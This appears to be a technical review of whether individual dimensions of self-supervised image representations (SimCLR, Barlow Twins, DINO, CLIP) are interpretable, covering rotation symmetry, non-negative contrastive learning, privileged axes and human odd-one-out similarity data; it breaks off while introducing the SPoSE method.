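# Interpreting individual learned dimensions of self-supervised image representations

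## Self-supervised image models, their dimensions and the odd-one-out task

A self-supervised image model is a neural network that has learned, without human labels, to turn a picture into a list of numbers. Its training task comes from the pictures themselves, for example matching two crops of the same photograph. The list is called the picture's representation and usually contains several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Similar pictures tend to have similar representations, and a simple classifier given only the representation can often identify what a photograph shows.

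Nobody decides in advance what each number in a self-supervised network's representation of an image should stand for. Unlike a network trained on labels, which has a named output for each category, a self-supervised network has no named parts. To interpret a dimension, meaning an axis along which every image receives a score, researchers gather the images that score highest on it and look for what those images share. They can then check whether other people see the same thing, and whether the dimension helps to predict which objects people find alike. What researchers can find this way depends a good deal on how the model learned its representation.

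### Learning from two views of one picture

Contrastive learning trains a model to represent two views of the same image similarly and views of different images differently. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced a simple example, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR takes a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two altered views of each by cropping a random part and resizing it, distorting the colours and blurring it. An encoder, by default the convolutional network ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation h of 2,048 numbers. A small projection network with one hidden layer then maps h to a shorter list z, 128 numbers by default. The loss, which training minimises, is calculated from z.

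The choice of alterations affects what the network learns. Crops of the same photograph usually share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match views by their colour histograms and learn little else. Stronger colour distortion makes those histograms less useful for matching. As they raised its strength from one eighth to full, the accuracy of a simple classifier on SimCLR's representations rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while that of a supervised ResNet-50 trained with the same distortions fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Training of this kind discourages a model from using colour as a cue, which is relevant to any search for a colour dimension in it.

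For a view i and its partner j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The function sim is cosine similarity, which scales both lists to length one, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The sum in the denominator runs over every other view in the batch, which includes the partner (the "positive") and the 2(N − 1) views of other pictures (the "negatives"). The fraction behaves like the probability of picking the right partner from among these views, and the loss is near zero when that probability is near one. The temperature τ sets how sharply the probability separates good matches from poor ones. In an invented example, a view has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 and 0.1 to two negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. At 0.1, the same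 similarities give a probability of 0.99 and almost no loss.

The name for this family of losses, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), where the task was to pick one true sample out of N. Chen and colleagues call their version NT-Xent. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still starts from the same formula, with cosine similarity, a temperature and K negatives. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write it with plain dot products (the same sum of products, without the scaling to length one) and point out that rotating all the lists together leaves such a loss unchanged. This rotation symmetry casts doubt on the meaning of single coordinates.

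The loss doesn't refer to categories. If a batch contains photographs of two different dogs, each counts as a negative for the other, so it isn't obvious why any dimension would group dogs. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tested how much category structure appears anyway. Their contrastive model takes five altered views of each image, moves them towards their average in a 128-dimensional space, and moves them away from the 4,096 most recent images. They then assigned each test image to one of 1,000 categories by a vote among its nearest neighbours in that space. The vote was right 37.3% of the time, against 3.5% for an untrained network and 58.8% for a network of the same design trained on category labels. Categories therefore do emerge from how images look, though less cleanly than they do with labels.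 Such a model could have both semantic dimensions, whose high-scoring images share a kind or a use, and visual dimensions, whose high-scoring images share a colour, shape or texture.

### Four models and the word "contrastive"

A network trained only to match two views of the same picture could succeed by giving every picture the same list of numbers, which would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the main self-supervised methods differ largely in how they avoid it. SimCLR trains the network to pick out the matching view from among views of other pictures, called negatives, which would be impossible if every picture had the same list.

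Barlow Twins has no negatives. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, pass two altered versions of a batch through the same network and compute the correlation C between every output coordinate for the first version and every output coordinate for the second. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each coordinate has the same value for both versions, and the second is small when different coordinates carry different information. λ sets the balance between them. Zbontar and colleagues acknowledge that the second sum plays a similar role to the negatives in InfoNCE, since both keep the outputs varied. But the second sum decorrelates coordinates, whereas InfoNCE separates images, so the method is not contrastive in the strict sense.

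DINO also avoids comparing different images. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) train a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network of the same design. The student sees large and small crops of a picture, while the teacher sees only the large ones. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. DINO prevents collapse by centring the teacher's output, which subtracts a running average so that no one output dominates, and by sharpening it so that the outputs don't all become equal.

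Caron and colleagues state that DINO uses no contrastive loss, and later reviews agree. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) lists DINO under self-distillation and does not mark it as contrastive. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) calls it a seminal work in non-contrastive learning, with DINOv2 as its direct successor. The distinction matters because people often use "contrastive" loosely for any method that compares two views, but a result about contrastive losses need not hold for DINO.

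CLIP is contrastive in the strict sense, but it pairs each image with a caption instead of a second view of the same image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text. In a batch of N pairs, the loss raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, using InfoNCE from image to text and from text to image. They note that earlier papers had described methods of this type as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Their own term, natural language supervision, is the accurate one. If CLIP turns out to have a dimension for food, the word "food" in thousands of captions may be the reason. Captions could not explain such a dimension in SimCLR, which is the only one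 of the four models that is both contrastive and trained without human words or labels.

### Coordinates, directions and extracted dimensions

The word "dimension" covers three different objects in this literature, and papers do not always stop to say which one they mean.

A coordinate is one of the numbers that a layer outputs. Many authors call it a unit or a neuron. In the representation (0.2, 1.1, 0.4), coordinate 2 is 1.1.

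A direction combines coordinates in fixed proportions. If an image's first two coordinates are 0.2 and 1.1, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives it a score of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.0. Each coordinate is also a direction, with all its weight on one number. There are infinitely many other directions, and any of them might track a property that no single coordinate tracks. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary, search for useful directions and commonly return thousands.

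In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) define an extracted dimension as a column of non-negative numbers, each giving one image's weight on that dimension. To obtain these columns, they computed how similar a model's representations are for every pair of images in a fixed set, then split this similarity matrix into a few non-negative parts. Their 162 vision models include supervised, self-supervised and image-text ones. Because the columns refer to images rather than to a model's own coordinates, columns from two models can be compared directly, even if one model outputs 384 numbers and the other 2,048. Mahner and colleagues chose this method partly because single neurons have no fixed counterpart from one model to the next. Its limitation is that a column covers only the images used to build the matrix, whereas a direction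 in a model's representation space can score any new image.

The choice of layer also affects what a dimension can represent. SimCLR's loss is computed on the projected list z, but Chen and colleagues discard the projection network after training and use h. In their tests, a simple classifier did more than 10% better on h than on z. They argue that training makes z insensitive to the alterations, so z loses information about them. To check this, they added rotation to the alterations and then trained small networks to predict from either layer how far a picture had been turned. The networks were right 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z, while guessing among the four possible angles would give 25%. Networks trained to distinguish original images from noisy ones reached 99.5% from h and 59.6% from z, against 50% for guessing. A dimension for orientation or graininess could therefore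 exist in h and be almost absent from z.

Other models follow the same practice. Zbontar and colleagues call the encoder's output "representations" and the projected lists "embeddings", which in their case are four times longer (8,192 numbers against 2,048). Caron and colleagues also use the output of the main network, without the projection head. CLIP has only a linear projection between its encoders and the loss, and Radford and colleagues noticed no difference in training efficiency between this and a non-linear projection. The difference in accuracy between layers can be small. In Konkle and Alvarez's contrastive model, the nearest-neighbour vote was right 37.3% of the time in the projected space and 37.1% in the layer before it.

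Researchers who compare many kinds of model usually refer to the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Mahner and colleagues analysed this layer because it is closest to the model's behaviour and combines conceptual with fine perceptual information. In SimCLR, the counterpart of this layer is h.

### THINGS and the odd-one-out task

Comparing dimensions across models, or between models and people, requires using the same pictures. Much of the work uses THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, with at least 12 photographs of each. To choose the objects, *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019) started with about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions that people had rated for concreteness, kept 8,671 concrete nouns, and cut these by hand to 3,397. Sorting out synonyms and double meanings (a bat can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment)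 left 3,228 concepts. The researchers then showed online workers a photograph of each concept and dropped those that the workers did not name as expected.

Hebart and colleagues removed by hand places such as gardens, people in roles such as doctor or pilot, and objects identifiable only by reading text on them. A dimension that responds to landscapes or lettering will therefore have few good examples in THINGS, and its highest-scoring images may suggest a different meaning.

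The human data come from the odd-one-out task. A participant sees photographs of three objects, without captions, and picks the one least like the other two, which is the same as choosing the most similar pair. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock. Someone may pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Over many triplets, each object appears in many contexts, and the choices reveal properties that a person asked to describe the object would probably never mention.

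The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, too many to collect judgements on them all. Zheng and colleagues worked from 1.45 million judgements. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used such judgements to look for the core dimensions of human object similarity. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), the total had grown to 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people.

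Zheng and colleagues also proposed the rule that links dimensions to choices. Give each object a list x of non-negative weights, one per dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that people judge i and j the most similar pair among i, j and k is then

$$p(\{i,j\}) = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j) + \exp(x_i \cdot x_k) + \exp(x_j \cdot x_k)}$$

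This rule is a softmax. It raises e to the power of each similarity, then divides each result by their total so that the three probabilities add up to one. InfoNCE has the same form, but it compares candidate partners for one view, while the choice rule compares the three possible pairs. *VICE* (2022) and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) both use Zheng and colleagues' rule unchanged.

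An invented example with three dimensions (animal, red and vehicle) shows how it works. The dog has weights (1.5, 0, 0), the robin (1.2, 0.8, 0) and the fire engine (0, 1.5, 1.0). The dog and robin share the animal dimension, which gives 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. The robin and fire engine share red, which gives 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The dog and fire engine share no dimension, which gives 0. The last two columns repeat the calculation without the animal dimension.

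| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Dot product | Probability | Dot product without "animal" | Probability without "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, robin | fire engine | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.19 |
| robin, fire engine | dog | 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| dog, fire engine | robin | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 |

The fire engine is the most likely odd one out when all three dimensions are used. If "animal" is removed, the dog becomes the most likely, because redness is then the only dimension any two of the objects share. Removing "vehicle" would change nothing, because only the fire engine has any weight on it. A dimension affects a choice only when at least two of the three objects score above zero on it, so a dimension that is important in general can have no effect in most triplets.

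The size of the weights matters as well as their pattern. Doubling every weight in the example raises the probability for the fire engine from 0.58 to 0.92. Zheng and colleagues left the lists unscaled so that the rule can describe pairs that people put together almost every time. They also tried distances instead of dot products and got slightly worse predictions.

Researchers can give a model the same test. One method, described in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), takes a network's penultimate-layer output for each of the three images, sets negative values to zero, computes the dot product of each pair and chooses the pair with the largest. The study simulated 20 million choices this way. The method always gives the same answer for the same network and triplet.

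People do not always agree on the odd one out, which limits how well any set of dimensions can predict their choices. Random guessing is right a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues showed each of 1,000 new triplets to 25 people. Using the 614 triplets that still had at least 20 usable answers, they estimated that a perfect predictor would be right 67.3% of the time, which is the noise ceiling. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between people, since the ceiling rose to about 86% when Hebart, Contier and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice. They treat 86% as an upper bound because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later.

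## Whether single coordinates of a contrastive representation mean anything

A model's own coordinates are the easiest dimensions to examine, because the model already computes them. But the images with the highest values on a SimCLR coordinate may have nothing in common, because SimCLR's loss compares whole vectors rather than individual coordinates.

### Rotation symmetry

InfoNCE depends on the representations only through their dot products. This is true of the version with cosine similarity too, since the length of a list is the square root of its dot product with itself. Now turn every representation by the same rotation, written as a matrix R. Every rotation satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list as it is. For two representations z_i and z_j,

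$$(Rz_i)\cdot(Rz_j) = z_i^\top R^\top R\, z_j = z_i^\top z_j = z_i\cdot z_j$$

All the dot products stay the same, so the loss does too. Wang and colleagues state the result for any unconstrained loss that depends only on the similarity or distance of pairs, which covers most, if not all, contrastive losses.

Four images and two coordinates are enough to show the consequence.

| Image | Before the turn | After a 45-degree turn |
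|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| cow | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| bus | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The dot product of the dog and the cow is 1 before the rotation and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 after it. For the dog and the car, it is 0 before and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 after. But the second coordinate, which used to distinguish the vehicles from the animals, is now 0.71 for all four images, so sorting by it would no longer separate them. The first coordinate still does, because it is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. In a representation with hundreds of coordinates, a random rotation would typically spread every distinction thinly across most of them.

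The proof shows that the loss does not favor any one set of axes, but something else might when a particular network is trained. The result also applies only if the network can produce the rotated vectors. SimCLR's network can do this for its projected vector z, because the last layer of the projection network is linear and multiplying its weights by R rotates every output.

Barlow Twins might seem to escape the problem, because its loss compares coordinates instead of images. A perfect solution makes the correlation matrix C equal to I. Each coordinate then has a correlation of 1 between the two altered versions of the batch, so once every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, both versions give the same list z. The zeros off the diagonal mean that different coordinates are uncorrelated. Together these facts give E[zzᵀ] = I, where E is the average over images. For the turned lists,

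$$E[(Rz)(Rz)^\top] = R\,E[zz^\top]R^\top = R\,I\,R^\top = I$$

After the rotation, the means are still 0 and the variances still 1, so the new correlation matrix is also I and the loss is still zero. A perfect Barlow Twins solution can therefore be rotated without changing the loss, as a SimCLR solution can.

Coordinates can be uncorrelated without being meaningful. Suppose the first coordinate separates animals (1) from vehicles (−1) and the second separates large things (1) from small ones (−1). A cow is at (1, 1), a dog at (1, −1), a bus at (−1, 1) and a car at (−1, −1). Rotating these points by 45 degrees moves them to (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), respectively. Both coordinates still have variance 1 and are still uncorrelated, but on the second, the cow is now highest, the car is lowest, and the dog and bus are tied in the middle.

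The coordinates of an imperfect Barlow Twins solution are less free to rotate, but this doesn't make them easier to interpret. If two uncorrelated coordinates match between the versions with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26. After a 45-degree rotation, both correlations are 0.7 and each coordinate has a correlation of 0.2 with the other, so the loss is 0.18 + 0.08λ. This is still 0.26 when λ = 1, but about 0.19 when λ = 0.1. When λ is below 1, the loss is therefore lower if each coordinate mixes content that matches well with content that matches badly.

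### Non-negative contrastive learning

Wang and colleagues remove the freedom by adding one operation to SimCLR. They pass the projected list through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and compute the loss from the result. In the example with four images, the 45-degree turn gave the car and the bus −0.71 on the first coordinate, which a ReLU cannot output. Swapping the two coordinates is the only change that preserves the dot products and keeps every number non-negative, and it only changes the order of the coordinates.

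The ReLU also makes the representations sparse. In an ordinary representation, two images can both score high on a coordinate and still have zero similarity, because negative products on other coordinates cancel the positive one. The ReLU removes negative values, so nothing cancels, and two images have zero similarity only if no coordinate is active for both. The loss lowers the similarity of different images, so it pushes them to share fewer active coordinates.

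Wang and colleagues connect the method to non-negative factorisation through a relative of InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$L = -2\,E[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)] + E[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2]$$

Here f(x) is the list for view x, x⁺ is another view of the same picture and x⁻ is an independently chosen view. Let P(x, x′) be the probability of drawing x and x′ as a matched pair, and P(x) the probability of drawing x alone. Make a table A with the entries P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)), and a table F whose row for x is √P(x) f(x). The squared difference between A and FFᵀ is

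$$\sum_{x,x'}\left[\frac{P(x,x')^2}{P(x)P(x')} - 2P(x,x')\,f(x)\cdot f(x') + P(x)P(x')\,(f(x)\cdot f(x'))^2\right]$$

The first term does not involve f, and the other two add up to L, so minimising the loss is the same as approximating A by FFᵀ. Requiring f to be non-negative turns this into a non-negative factorisation of A. A has a row for every possible view of every picture, so it is far too large to write down, but contrastive training only has to sample pairs from it. The equivalence is exact for the spectral loss, but most of the experiments use InfoNCE, for which the argument is only a heuristic.

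A further theorem gives conditions under which the solution is unique apart from the order of the coordinates. Wang and colleagues assume that the data contain hidden classes and that the two views in a matched pair are independent draws from the same class. They also assume that each class has at least one view belonging to it alone, and that there are as many coordinates as classes. The best representation then has the coordinates

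$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{P(c_j \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c_j)}}$$

Coordinate j is the probability that view x belongs to class j, scaled by how common the class is.

The proof starts from the fact that this solution reproduces A exactly, so any other exact solution of the same size must equal it multiplied by an orthogonal matrix T, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The list for a view that belongs only to class j has one non-zero number, in position j, so multiplying the list by T gives a multiple of T's jth row. The result must be non-negative, so that row contains no negative numbers, and the same argument applies to every other row. The rows of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular, and non-negative rows can be perpendicular only if no column is non-zero in two of them. Each row therefore has a single non-zero entry, and T only reorders the coordinates.

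The solution is unique only if some views belong to one class alone. If the animals were at (0.9, 0.3) and the vehicles at (0.3, 0.9), both groups could be rotated by up to 18 degrees in either direction without making any coordinate negative, so the solution would not be unique. Real data seem to come close to the assumption without meeting it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the sparsest images had two active coordinates, not one.

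The assumption about matched pairs is harder to accept. Critics had called it unrealistic because two crops of one photograph resemble each other more than two photographs of dogs do. Wang and colleagues reply that the hidden classes can be much finer than human labels, in the extreme case one class per photograph. This answers the objection but makes the theorem somewhat less relevant to interpretation, because a coordinate that stands for a single photograph would be unique but would not be a concept. The theorem establishes that the axes are fixed, but whether people can understand them is an empirical question.

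The table below compares SimCLR with its non-negative version. Both use ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50. All figures except the share of zeros are for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation. SEPIN@k estimates how much information about an image each coordinate carries that all the others lack, and averages the k highest estimates.

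| Measure | SimCLR | Non-negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in an image's list z | none | about 90% |
| SEPIN@10 (× 100) | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| SEPIN@100 (× 100) | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| SEPIN, all coordinates (× 100) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Linear probe on the encoder's output h | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| Linear probe on z, all 2,048 coordinates | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Linear probe on z, 512 most active coordinates | 66.5% | 68.9% |
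| Linear probe on z, 512 random coordinates | 66.2% | 64.3% |

The non-negative model scores much higher than SimCLR on SEPIN for its best coordinates, but the advantage disappears in the average over all coordinates. A minority of its coordinates are distinctive and many are no better than SimCLR's, so one picked at random may well be disappointing. Some coordinates are useless because they never vary. In one model, 86 of 512 were zero for every image.

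In the last two rows, SimCLR's result hardly depends on which quarter of the coordinates the classifier receives, as one would expect if each distinction is spread over all of them. In the non-negative version, the choice makes a difference of 4.6 percentage points, so individual coordinates carry specific information.

Penalizing the size of the values is a more familiar way to make representations sparse, but it worked badly in a comparison on CIFAR-10 with the spectral loss. The ReLU made 70% of the values zero, while the penalty made 0.03% zero and lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%.

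The constraint applies only to z, which most researchers discard in favour of the richer h. Researchers who want the readable coordinates have to use z instead.

### The Bayesian variant

In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) try to fix a fault in this method that arises because many photographs share a background. Two views of a bird against a blue sky form a matched pair, so the loss is lower if both score high on a coordinate for sky. But a bird and an aeroplane against the same sky are negatives, and the loss is lower if they do not both score high on it. Cui and colleagues argue that training keeps pushing such a coordinate up and down, so it never settles and ends up representing a mixture of things.

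Their model, BayesNCL, has a second, small network that computes a probability for each coordinate of each image. The model keeps the coordinate's value if the probability is above 0.5 and otherwise sets it to zero. An added loss term penalises probabilities that stray from a low target, so keeping a coordinate on raises the loss. A coordinate active in nearly every image does little to tell images apart, so keeping it on rarely improves the rest of the loss enough to offset the penalty.

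Cui and colleagues measure consistency, the degree to which the images that activate a coordinate belong to a single category. On ImageNet-100, BayesNCL scores 36.14, the non-negative method 14.93 and SimCLR 1.00. Their linear-probe accuracies are 70.4%, 69.6% and 68.3%, respectively, so the gain in consistency does not reduce accuracy. Consistency depends strongly on the form of the gate. A version that opened and closed its gates partly at random scored 11.66, lower than the model with no gate.

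With 100 equally common categories, a coordinate scores 1.00 if every image counts as active on it. SimCLR's values are almost never zero, so we cannot tell from this score whether the images with the *highest* values on a SimCLR coordinate have something in common. The measure is also biased towards semantic dimensions. A coordinate that responded only to blue sky would be easy to understand, but it would score badly because images of birds, aeroplanes and kites would all activate it. BayesNCL is designed to suppress such coordinates, which makes it a poor choice for finding visual dimensions. Its representation as a whole still contains information about backgrounds, since a linear classifier could identify the background of bird photographs 93.4% of the time with BayesNCL and 93.3% with the ungated method.

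Some direct evidence for the conflict comes from training on CIFAR-100, where coordinates of the non-negative model that were active more often also tended to have more variable gradients, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.82. BayesNCL weakened this link unevenly, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.64.

### Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found many coordinates that respond to recognisable kinds of image in an ordinary self-supervised model, although all of the above suggests that such coordinates should be unreadable. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet with the Barlow Twins loss, then used a procedure that neuroscientists use to locate face-selective areas in the brain. They showed the network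 greyscale images of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects (288 of each), along with 144 scrambled images. A coordinate counted as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than to each of the other groups, and likewise for bodies, scenes and words.

In fc6, the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained AlexNet. The untrained result shows how lenient a test of averages can be. The trained units were more strongly selective, however, and only they kept their preferences on a separate set of colour images. Prince and colleagues also found selective units for all four categories in an AlexNet trained on labels and in Konkle and Alvarez's strictly contrastive model, though fewer for bodies in the contrastive model.

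They then tested whether the network relies on these units. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen network to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories, with a penalty that kept most of the classifier's connection weights near zero. The correct category was among the classifier's top five predictions 61.5% of the time. Next they set all the units selective for one category to zero in every ReLU layer of the network and measured how the classifier's results changed for each ImageNet category.

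Removing the face units reduced accuracy most for several breeds of dog and for objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by 53.2 percentage points, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten by 2.4 points. The scene units mattered for places and large objects, the body units for animals and clothing, and the word units for insects and objects such as padlocks and wallets. ImageNet has few images of text, and Prince and colleagues suggest that this may be why the word units helped identify thin-lined insects. If so, the label "word unit" describes only how the unit responded to one set of test images.

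When Prince and colleagues removed a group of units, accuracy fell more for categories that had activated the group more strongly (an average correlation of −0.57). When they removed equally large random groups, the correlation was close to zero and no categories stood out.

This is good evidence that groups of coordinates in a self-supervised network have different functions. It is weaker evidence about single coordinates, since each removal silenced a whole group across several layers. It also doesn't show that the coordinates are better than other directions. If face images form a cluster in fc6, faces would also score higher on average along many random directions in that layer. Testing this would require a comparison with random directions, but the control experiment removed random units.

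*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) examines single coordinates of representations learned by BYOL, a self-supervised method without negatives, using computer-drawn shapes whose position, size and form are known exactly. Some coordinates tracked one property, others several, and others none. On drawings of cars, the type of car and its viewing angle were spread over many coordinates. In a large representation, a few coordinates will look meaningful by luck. On one standard measure, a random, untrained model with 1,000 coordinates scored about as well as many trained models with ten.

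### Privileged axes

Work on privileged axes compares single coordinates with other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a privileged basis as a set of directions that an activation function, such as a ReLU, or another function in the network singles out. If a network has such axes, rotating its representation should destroy something, even though the dot products stay the same.

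Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, devised a test of whether a network's axes are arbitrary. They show the same images to two trained networks and match the units whose responses are most alike. If the networks differ in size, a unit's match can be split among several partners. The score is the average correlation between matched units. They then turn one network's representation little by little towards a random rotation. If its axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same, because the turned axes would match the other network as well as the original ones did.

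The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. This held for two networks of the same design that started from different random weights, for networks of different designs, and for networks trained on different datasets. All of these networks were supervised. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) also reports consistent axes across networks with different learning objectives, and between networks and brains, but the conference abstract does not name the objectives or give scores. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) applies the same gradual rotation to language models and adds a comparison with the best rotation an optimiser can find. This comparison is useful because a random rotation is easy to beat, and the best one indicates how far the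 score could rise above that of the original axes.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) points partly the other way. Brown and colleagues took a supervised network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to one layer just before its ReLU, froze it, and retrained the layers above. They repeated this layer by layer. The later layers could not undo the rotation, as they could have in a network without ReLUs, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the axes mattered. But when they matched the units of two separately trained networks, the match was far from perfect, did not improve in wider networks, and was usually worse than between two untrained networks.

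The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compare networks' axes with rotated ones and find that the axes are more alike across networks than chance would produce. Brown and colleagues test whether two networks learn the same axes and find that they do not. A network can depend heavily on its own axes while an equally good network depends on a different set. Copying the first two blocks of one network into a second and freezing them made the second network's later axes much more similar to the first's, which suggests that chance differences early in training strongly influence which axes a network learns.

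Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether some axes are better for the task. They trained 180 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised agreement with the axes of a reference network. At every layer, the networks rewarded for agreement were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, their measure of agreement also depends on how the images are arranged overall, so the penalised networks may have lost accuracy partly because they had to arrange the images differently.

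### Where the preference comes from

The loss is symmetric under rotation, but several operations in a network treat each coordinate separately. ReLU, the clearest case, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back restores (1, −1). Prince and colleagues point out that rotating a layer does not change what a linear classifier could read from it, but does change what passes through a ReLU to the next layer. Khosla and Williams also suggest ReLU as the likely cause of the shared axes, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues more generally that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of the task.

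Some kinds of normalisation have a similar effect. Batch normalisation divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation over a batch. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1, this leaves them uncorrelated and equally spread. If they are first rotated by 45 degrees, both have a standard deviation of 1.58 and their correlation is 0.6, which dividing each by 1.58 does not remove, so the result depends on the axes. Dividing a whole vector by its length, as cosine similarity does, does not depend on the axes.

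Optimisers also differ in whether they favour particular axes. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by a multiple of the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates the whole course of training. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. For a gradient of (1, 0), its first step is proportional to (1, 0). If that gradient is rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the step is proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer. LARS, which Cui and colleagues used for all their models, scales the step for a whole layer and so favours no axes within it. The arithmetic shows that batch normalisation and Adam can favour particular axes, but the experiments described here concern ReLU-like functions and do not measure how much batch normalisation or Adam contributes.

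SimCLR can have arbitrary axes in z but privileged axes in h, the layer before it, because the two are computed differently. If z is the direct output of a linear layer and the optimiser treats all directions alike, any rotation of z is as likely as any other. In a ResNet, h is an average of ReLU outputs over positions in the image, so its coordinates are never negative. A rotation would generally make some of them negative, which the encoder cannot produce. This does not fix the axes completely, because small rotations are still possible if no image comes close to zero on a coordinate. The uniqueness theorem needs its pure examples for the same reason.

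### When to read coordinates directly

A researcher can reasonably start from the coordinates if the network applies a ReLU or something similar to each of them separately.

| Layer | Operation on separate coordinates | Are the coordinates worth reading? |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, projected list z | none, if the last layer is purely linear | no |
| SimCLR, encoder output h (ResNet) | ReLU, then averaging | perhaps, after a check |
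| Barlow Twins AlexNet, fc6 after its ReLU | ReLU | yes, at least for groups of units |
| Non-negative SimCLR or BayesNCL, list z | ReLU | yes, starting with the most active |
| Vision transformer (DINO, some CLIP models), output | no ReLU, though normalisation may rescale each coordinate | only if a check supports it |

Researchers can test whether single coordinates are meaningful by applying a random rotation to the layer's activations and collecting the highest-scoring images for each new axis. Observers then judge these images in the same way as those for the original coordinates, ideally without knowing which are which. If the original coordinates are clearly easier to understand, they are worth interpreting individually. If not, any meaning found in them would also have been found along random directions, and it is better to extract dimensions after training, by factorisation or with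 a sparse autoencoder.

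## Extracting interpretable dimensions from a trained model

If a model's own coordinates are hard to interpret, a researcher can compute new dimensions from its representations. One method uses the representations to pick the odd one out in millions of image triplets, then looks for dimensions that predict those choices. Another factors a matrix of image similarities into non-negative dimensions. Both usually produce a few dozen dimensions, each of which assigns a single score to a whole image. Sparse autoencoders instead represent the model's activations using a dictionary of thousands of features, many of which respond to only part of an image.

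### SPoSE and the human dimensions

Zheng and colleagues developed SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) to find the dimensions behind human odd-one-out choices. Its input is a list of triplets with the pair that people chose as most similar in each. Its output is a table X with a row for each object and a column for each dimension. Training starts from random weights and looks for the non-negative table that minimises

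$$-\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p(\{y_s,z_s\}\mid\{i_s,j_s,k_s\},X)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{f}X_{if}$$

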